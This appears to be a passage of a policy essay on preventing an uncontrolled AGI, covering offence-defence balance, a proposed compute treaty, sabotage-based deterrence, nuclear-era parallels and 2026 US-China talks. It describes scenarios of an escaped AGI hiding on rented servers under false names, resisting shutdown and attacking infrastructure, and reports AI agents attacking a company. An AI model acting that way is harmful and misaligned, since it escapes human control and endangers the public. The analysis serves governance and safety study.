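Aligned AGIs would not need air, so they could survive an attack on the atmosphere and then destroy the attacker's computers. Retaliation would not save the people killed in the attack, but the threat of it might deter an AGI that wanted to keep existing. The attacker would have to believe that the aligned systems could find all its copies and would still have electricity.

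O'Keefe thinks the offence-defence balance is still relevant despite these differences. For example, to decide how much to worry about an AGI using nuclear weapons, people need to know whether they could stop it from seizing control of the weapons.

### Why cheaper defences may not be enough

Many people who worry about these dangers want to speed up vaccines, secure software and other defensive technology. One critic, who calls the simplest version of this idea "naive defensive acceleration", objects that whether a technology is defensive depends on who has it, what they want, and what their opponents do next.

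The critic's example starts with two rival countries, one on an open plain and the other in the mountains. To conquer half of the mountain country, the plains country would have to spend $3 for every $1 its neighbour spends on defence. To protect itself, it would have to spend $6 for every $1 the neighbour spends on attack. Defending is therefore twice as expensive for it as attacking, so it has reason to strike first in a crisis, even though the 3-to-1 cost of conquest seems to favour peace. The mountain country has an advantage in both roles, but a larger one in attack.

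Now the country on the plain builds a wall along all its borders, which cuts its cost of defence from $6 to $1. Neither of the two countries now has an incentive to attack the other. But a third country has a stock of biological weapons, which it has never used because the disease would spread back to its own people. The wall makes that spread much less likely, so the third country is more likely to use the weapons, and the resulting war would be far worse than the one the wall made less likely. The critic thinks alliances and capable governments are at least as important as defensive technology, but does not oppose the technology.

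People who prepare for an uncontrolled AGI could make a similar mistake. They have to defend their power grid when it attacks, but they also have to attack when they try to shut it down. If every rented server had flawless software, the AGI would find it much harder to break in. But it could rent some of those servers under a false name, and then the police could not break in to remove it. They would need the owners' help, or some other legal means of access that the AGI could not also use.

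Partial progress on defence might even make conflict between states worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with little military spending. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, because they have to spend heavily to deter attacks and any war that breaks out is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short. If a government in that last situation improved its defences only a little, it could end up in the worst one.

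That result applies to governments that own AGIs and fear one another. It applies much less to an escaped AGI that intends to attack anyway, since each improvement in the defences would simply make its attack more likely to fail.

### What nobody has measured

Computer security is the field with the most evidence, but even there researchers do not know whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks, but could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Although one of its sources counted 87 per cent more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than the year before, the report judged that AI had probably contributed less than other causes to the rise in this kind of crime. Some apparent increases may be due only to defenders getting better at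 noticing attacks.

Tests can overstate an AI model's abilities if it saw the answers during training, or understate them if the testers did not know how to get its best performance. Most tests measure separate skills, and few measure a whole attack. The findings can also go out of date quickly. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no AI was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish without human help, but five months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

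There is even less evidence about defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many measures that could help society withstand attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups, but says that hardly anyone has studied how well they work against AI. Hospitals and power companies also have no standard way to check whether a defensive AI tool is reliable enough to use, while attackers can try a tool and discard it if it fails.

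Governments and developers partly control the balance between attack and defence, because they decide who gets access to the best models and which research to fund. Researchers could measure some of this balance directly by having equally capable models attack and defend the same simulated network. They could then increase the computing power on both sides to see whether the attacker's success eventually falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. This would provide some evidence about software, but not about how two AGIs would fight over laboratories, factories or the trust of the people who run them.

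## Preventing later AGI by agreement and enforcement

Nobody knows whether aligned AGIs would win a fight against an uncontrolled one, so governments may prefer to prevent an uncontrolled AGI from being built. Unlike companies, they can forbid dangerous projects at home, inspect factories and data centres, and pressure countries that refuse to do the same.

Enforcing a ban requires control over something that every AGI project uses. Specialised chips are the best candidate, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computation used for training, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since drafted a much more detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the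 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

### A treaty on chips and training

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of its Executive Council, and each could veto the council's decisions. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, someone would probably catch up within a couple of years.

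Each member state would first have to find, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

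Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Older chips would be harder to track. Intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

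The second task is to limit training. The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
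| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

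Inspectors then have to check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to compare the results. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow cables between the chips would largely rule out training. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

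The draft also bans research into better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much stronger or cheaper to train. American and Chinese officials could interview the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and keep track of where they work. Member states would offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret project.

A country that suspects a breach can demand an explanation within five days. The council can then order an inspection, and the suspected country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The penalties for a breach start with closer monitoring, sanctions and the loss of chips. As a last resort, members could act pre-emptively to stop a project, which the draft treats as self-defence.

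The council must approve each of these inspections unanimously, so either the United States or China could block inspections of its own sites. The other country would still have its satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious. But that country would have to choose between tolerating a possible secret project and acting on incomplete evidence.

### How long a secret project would take

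The time available to catch a violator depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, but they would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger. That larger run would take 10,000 chips about four months and 100,000 chips about 12 days.

If a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ FLOP, only a very large site could train it quickly, and such a site would be hard to hide. If 10²⁴ is enough, inspectors would have less than two weeks to find the cluster, and they might not be able to find it at all. Nobody knows which figure is closer to correct, so the draft sets its limit low.

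### Why the limits have to keep falling

A fixed limit gets weaker every year as the computation needed for a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold per year, which is at the low end of recent estimates. The table shows how far the limits would have to fall to keep the same capability out of reach.

| Years after signing | Training limit, 3-fold yearly fall | Unmonitored chips, 3-fold fall | Training limit, 10-fold yearly fall | Unmonitored chips, 10-fold fall |
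|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 5 | 10²³ | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 10²² | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 × 10²² | 0.6 | 10²¹ | 0.02 |

Even at the slower rate, governments would have to monitor individual H100s within three years. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

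This is why they want to restrict research. If the restrictions slowed the fall in the computation needed to 1.2-fold a year, the limit would take about 15 years to drop from 16 chips to one, compared with two and a half years at the threefold rate. But a single discovery could undo much of this delay. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. A small group with ordinary computers might also find a different way to build AI.

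The treaty would be harder to enforce if an AGI already existed. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Once such a system existed, inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for as well as which new ones they train. An AGI running on approved chips could do forbidden research, and anyone who stole a copy would have an AGI without having to train one. A treaty signed during the interim period would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than the draft provides. However, governments may not take the danger seriously enough to sign any earlier.

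### What aligned AI could add, and at what cost

An aligned AGI could make some of this monitoring much easier. It could compare chip sales, electricity bills and satellite images from many countries to look for undeclared computing power. It could also inspect a company's training code, report only whether the code broke the rules, and then delete its copy. Companies and armies might accept an AI inspector more readily than a human one, because humans can't forget trade secrets on request.

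An AGI could also help design chips that report how their owners use them and resist tampering. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected such chips to take two to five years to develop. An AGI might shorten that time, but factories would still have to make the new chips, or technicians would have to modify the old ones.

As with nuclear warning systems, each government would want an AI that it trusts. Each could use its own to analyse the same evidence, or both could examine a simpler system line by line before using it. They would also need a way to settle disagreements between their systems. If the American AI classified a building as a secret data centre and the Chinese one classified it as a warehouse, people would still have to inspect it.

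Monitoring people is more troubling than monitoring chips. Suppose an AI watches 10 million people with some technical knowledge of AI, ten of whom are working on a secret project. If it flags all ten but also flags one innocent person in a thousand, investigators will have about 10,000 innocent suspects. They would have to search many homes and read a great deal of private correspondence to find the ten.

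The research ban would also limit what people may publish and teach. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent, since it made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but they consider the race to superintelligence a greater threat to liberty, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is strong if the treaty works, but if it fails, people may end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

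### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also try to stop one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed about to dominate the others with a far superior AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in an extreme case bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

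Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are so vulnerable. They want governments to make the threat clearer and safer, for example by agreeing on how attacks would escalate and building data centres far from cities. The threat can work without being certain, since a 20 per cent chance of losing a $50 billion data centre is an expected loss of $10 billion.

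Critics doubt that states could see enough to use such a threat well. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A better training method can exist in a few files, which makes it much harder to see than a missile launch. A government might miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one. AI may also improve so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to strike. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a nuclear war.

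Sabotage may only delay a project. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later had many more. An AI company with backups in several countries might recover faster.

MAIM is also poorly suited to preventing an uncontrolled AGI. It deters governments that understand the danger and want to dominate others. It would do less to deter a careless company that believes its system is safe, and nothing to stop an AGI that has already escaped. It could still support a treaty, because a state that knows where all the large data centres are can threaten them more credibly.

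### Four years with the only bomb

The United States once had a head start in a dangerous technology, nuclear weapons, and tried to keep others from catching up. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In those 49 months, American leaders considered both an international agreement and the use of force.

In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. They did not think inspectors could reliably prevent cheating if each country kept its own plants. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and let no country veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the new system was working.

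The Soviet Union countered that countries should first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, then discuss enforcement. It also insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further without Soviet consent.

The disagreement over timing was hard to resolve because whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Stalin saw the inspections as spying and expected America's allies to outvote him. He had also given his own bomb project the highest priority in August 1945, so he may never have intended to accept a ban. In July 1946, while the talks continued, the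 United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

Some people favoured using or threatening force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of the country's industrial capacity but would not by themselves force it to surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Many American officials also considered an unprovoked attack immoral, and in 1950 Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

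The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. The Soviets found enough ore in territory they controlled, including East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had also given Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

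Later efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons did much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. American alliances gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need to build bombs, and exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment. States sometimes used force, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But as Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

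### Where the comparison fails

Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries counts as a fair success because each of them has so far had reason not to use its bombs, but having nine groups that could each lose control of an AGI would be much more dangerous. A single escape might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the threat of retaliation might not deter an escaped system as it does a government.

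AGI also differs from nuclear weapons in the materials it requires. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and producing that much still takes a reactor and a chemical plant. The computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls every year. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but their engineers still had to spend years producing the plutonium. Someone who stole an AGI's weights could run it at once on chips they already owned. Most countries could also do without nuclear weapons at little economic cost, while companies and armies everywhere want better AI.

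Some differences favour an AI agreement. In 1946 the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb to become safer and more powerful. No government would benefit from an AGI that nobody controls, so the United States and China have a stronger common interest than Truman and Stalin had. The two countries could also keep using the AI they already have, whereas Baruch's plan would eventually have taken away America's bombs. The chip industry looks even easier to control than uranium ore did, although China is now building its own. Groves's mistake shows the risk of relying on one scarce input.

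The dispute over who moves first could easily return. If an American company had the only AGI, the United States might offer to share its benefits once everyone else had stopped their projects. China would have as much reason to distrust that offer as Stalin had to distrust Baruch's. China might accept if both countries stopped at the same time, or if it controlled part of the computing power that ran the AGI. But the two governments would have to agree within a few months, whereas American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree in four years.

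### The calls to slow down in 2026

Several heads of AI companies have begun to ask for a slower pace. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He wants companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and governments to seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

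Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause mistaken because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal.

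On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. But the accord is voluntary, and even the companies' promise to admit evaluators may be weaker than it sounded. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their trade secrets.

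*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, calls for legislation that would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

That would gain much less than the year or two he had hoped for. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively if it kept this up throughout takeoff. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would gain only two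 or three days if other research continued. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they show how little time a company gains by delaying one step while it speeds up the others.

Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe requires many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, where he works, sets out a plan for a delay until 2040 that depends on the American and Chinese governments acting together. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this plan an arms control deal. Unlike the MIRI draft, the plan would let companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly and under joint regulation.

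The two governments are still far from such a deal. In 2024 American officials went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese side dismissed their fears of runaway systems and raised American limits on chip exports instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Both governments became more interested in talking this spring, after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do.

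In September Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times had already attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei does want to hold China back in one respect, since he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

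The incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might convince Beijing that it was not an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

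Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two leaders also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

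Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Such rules may lengthen America's lead, but they also strengthen Beijing's suspicion that talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back.

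Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to start with small confidence-building steps, and the incident channel could be one. But so far neither government has offered to limit training or let the other inspect its data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
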